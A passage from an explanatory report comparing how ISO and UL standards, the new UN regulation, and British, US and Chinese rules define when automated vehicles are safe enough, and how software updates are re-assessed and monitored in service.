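Under ISO 34502, a 2022 standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, an automated vehicle must prevent a crash in a critical scenario if the scenario is reasonably foreseeable and a competent and careful human driver could prevent the crash. A cut-in at 15 metres might meet both conditions, whereas a cut-in at 2 metres is foreseeable but too close for a human driver to avoid the crash.

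TNO's search for the range of cut-ins that a manufacturer should foresee serves this purpose. But the word "foreseeable" creates a loophole. A situation missing from every library may look unforeseeable, so a manufacturer with a poor library could have fewer duties than one that searched thoroughly. Regulators can partly close this loophole by using an independent library to decide what counts as foreseeable.

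ISO 34505 deals with the next step, which is to turn scenarios into test cases with defined conditions and expected results, and to judge how well the test cases cover what needs testing.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, centres on the safety case, the documented argument that Waymo and Motional also use. It sets no general threshold for allowing a vehicle on the road. The company has to support each claim with evidence and keep checking it after release. For example, a company might claim that its library contains nearly all the situations in Phoenix, and attach an indicator to that claim, such as no more than one new type of conflict per 100,000 miles. If its cars encounter five in that distance, the claim is wrong and the company has to revise its argument, even if nobody has been hurt. Of all these standards, UL 4600 fits best with an estimate of missing mass, although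 the company chooses its own indicators and limits.

All four standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the same requirements for self-driving vehicles in two votes, because two groups of countries follow different treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement will accept vehicles approved in one another's territory, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. Under that agreement, the text is Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

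The version for the 1958 agreement, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force as of December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July that the regulation will be considered adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It would take effect on the day of adoption, at the end of January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a news agency report from June, predicted that it would take effect within about a month, which the treaty's timetable does not allow.

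The regulation sets no numerical limit like the EU's 10⁻⁷. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, describes only qualitative requirements, such as that the vehicle's driving must not cause a collision. The manufacturer must present a safety case, run a safety management system that auditors inspect, and test in simulation, on tracks and on roads. According to WAM, the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

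This lets authorities judge a lorry on a motorway and a shuttle in a town centre under one law, which would be hard to do with a fixed list of tests. But two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same safety case, and under the 1958 agreement the more lenient approval would count in every participating country. Much will depend on the guidance that the UN's working groups are also writing on how to interpret the regulation.

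### Britain, the United States and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. The Act gives no crash rate for such drivers, so the government has to define a standard that can be tested. In 2025 it planned to have the full approval system running in the second half of 2027.

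In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and as of March 2026, according to Sidley, no federal regulation specifically covered automated driving. The UN text does not change this by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries in the 1998 agreement should either start a process to adopt all or part of the text or explain in writing why they cannot. Sidley is almost certain that the United States will not write the text into its own regulations, but expects it to influence what evidence American regulators find credible. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would extend NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the states' differing rules with a federal framework. For now, NHTSA acts mainly after vehicles are released, through investigations and recalls.

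China has chosen more detailed rules. Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026) reports that a mandatory national standard was complete and awaiting approval in June. The standard covers the core of the UN text and adds uniform test scenarios, along with separate requirements for vehicles that need a person ready to take over and for those that don't. As with any published test, companies can tune their software to these scenarios.

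### Four meanings of "enough"

A company could claim that its car is safe enough because it crashes less than the average driver. The EU's 2022 definition of unreasonable risk is close to this standard. The best argument for the standard is that more people could die while we wait for safer cars. If cars only 10% safer than the average driver replaced all driving in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, about 4,000 fewer people would die each year. Waiting a decade for something better could therefore mean tens of thousands more deaths.

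However, the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. If they drive 10% of the miles and cause half the crashes, everyone else crashes at 56% of the average rate. A car that crashes 20% less often than average would still crash 44% more often than those other drivers. The average crash rate can also fall while the risk rises for one group, such as children getting off a school bus.

Comparison with a careful driver avoids the first problem and matches what the law already expects of people. Testers can also apply it to one situation at a time, as Waymo does with its reference driver. The standard is clear even for risks that only automation creates, since no careful driver brakes hard for a manhole cover. But nobody has measured the crash rate of careful drivers across a whole operating domain, so the result depends on how testers model them. The comparison can also be too lenient,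 because a computer can react faster than any person and there is little reason to excuse a crash it could easily have avoided. Lawmakers can demand more, as the European cut-in rule shows.

A fixed number such as 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour does not depend on such a model, and engineers can divide it among scenario types. But nobody can test it directly before release, so the manufacturer has to multiply many estimates together, and an error in one of them can change the result tenfold. The choice of unit also matters, because one death in 10 million hours means one in 150 million km for a shuttle averaging 15 km/h and one in a billion km for a lorry averaging 100 km/h.

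British workplace safety law uses another principle, that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing risk until the cost of the next improvement is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Waymo's cars hit chains and gates for two years without hurting anyone. Those collisions would hardly have affected a comparison with average drivers, but under this principle Waymo would have had to correct a known fault as soon as it reasonably could. The principle also allows a company to stop making improvements, because correcting for a hazard that occurs once in a billion kilometres may not be worth the cost. However, the company usually estimates both the cost and the benefit itself, and it cannot estimate the benefit of preventing a situation that nobody has thought of.

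ISO 21448 lets manufacturers base their acceptance criteria on any of these ideas, and combining them works better than using one alone. An overall limit, whether a fixed number or a human crash rate, caps the total harm. Comparing the car with a careful driver in each type of situation reveals poor results that the total would hide. The duty to make reasonable improvements applies even when the car is well below the limit.

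### What happens when the software changes

After an update, the frequencies pᵢ and the missing mass m in the residual-risk formula stay valid because they describe the traffic, but engineers have to estimate the failure rates fᵢ and f_u again. The rules differ on who checks that engineers have made these new estimates.

| Rule | What counts as enough | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | The manufacturer's own criteria and targets | Repeat the analysis and tests that the change affects |
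| ISO 34502 and 34505 | No crash in foreseeable, preventable scenarios, with suitable test cases | Rerun the tests; no approval step |
| UL 4600 | A supported safety case | Revise the safety case and its evidence |
| EU 2022/1426 | No unreasonable risk, minimum scenarios, indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ | Follow UN Regulation No. 156 |
| UN automated driving rules | A safety case and the level of a competent human driver | Keep the safety case current; type-approval countries also check changes to the approved vehicle |
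| British Act | The level of a careful and competent driver | Continue to meet the standard or risk losing authorisation |
| US federal law | No unreasonable safety defect | No prior approval; recall if a defect appears |
| Chinese draft standard | Detailed requirements and uniform test scenarios | A separate mandatory standard covers software updates |

UN Regulation No. 156 requires a manufacturer to assess whether an update affects anything that an authority has approved. If it does, the authority must extend the approval or issue a new one before the update goes out. This assessment works well for conventional software, where engineers can often tell which functions a change affects, but it is less reliable for retrained networks. Waymo's school bus fault came from a change in how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. An engineer assessing that change beforehand might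 well not have foreseen that it could affect the car's behavior around stopped school buses.

An authority could require a broad set of regression tests for every retrained version and keep some of the scenarios secret. If updates are frequent, a full approval for each one would take too long and might delay urgent corrections, so the authority would probably have to rely on automated tests and review only the larger changes itself.

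Monitoring in service is needed to find problems that the tests miss. Sidley explains that the UN draft requires manufacturers to investigate safety-relevant events, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to revise their list of hazards. The EU regulation also requires the car to store the software version with every recorded event, including collisions and emergency manoeuvres. If the manufacturer counts the hours driven on each version, an authority can calculate a separate event rate for each version instead of one average over years of releases.

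Even then, a rare fault takes time to show. Suppose an update introduces a fault that causes one dangerous event every 100,000 hours, and the fleet drives 20,000 hours a day. The first event would come after five days on average, but there is a 5% chance that none would occur in the first 15 days. If the manufacturer first installs the update in only a tenth of its cars, it has to wait about 150 days for the chance of seeing no event to fall to 5%.
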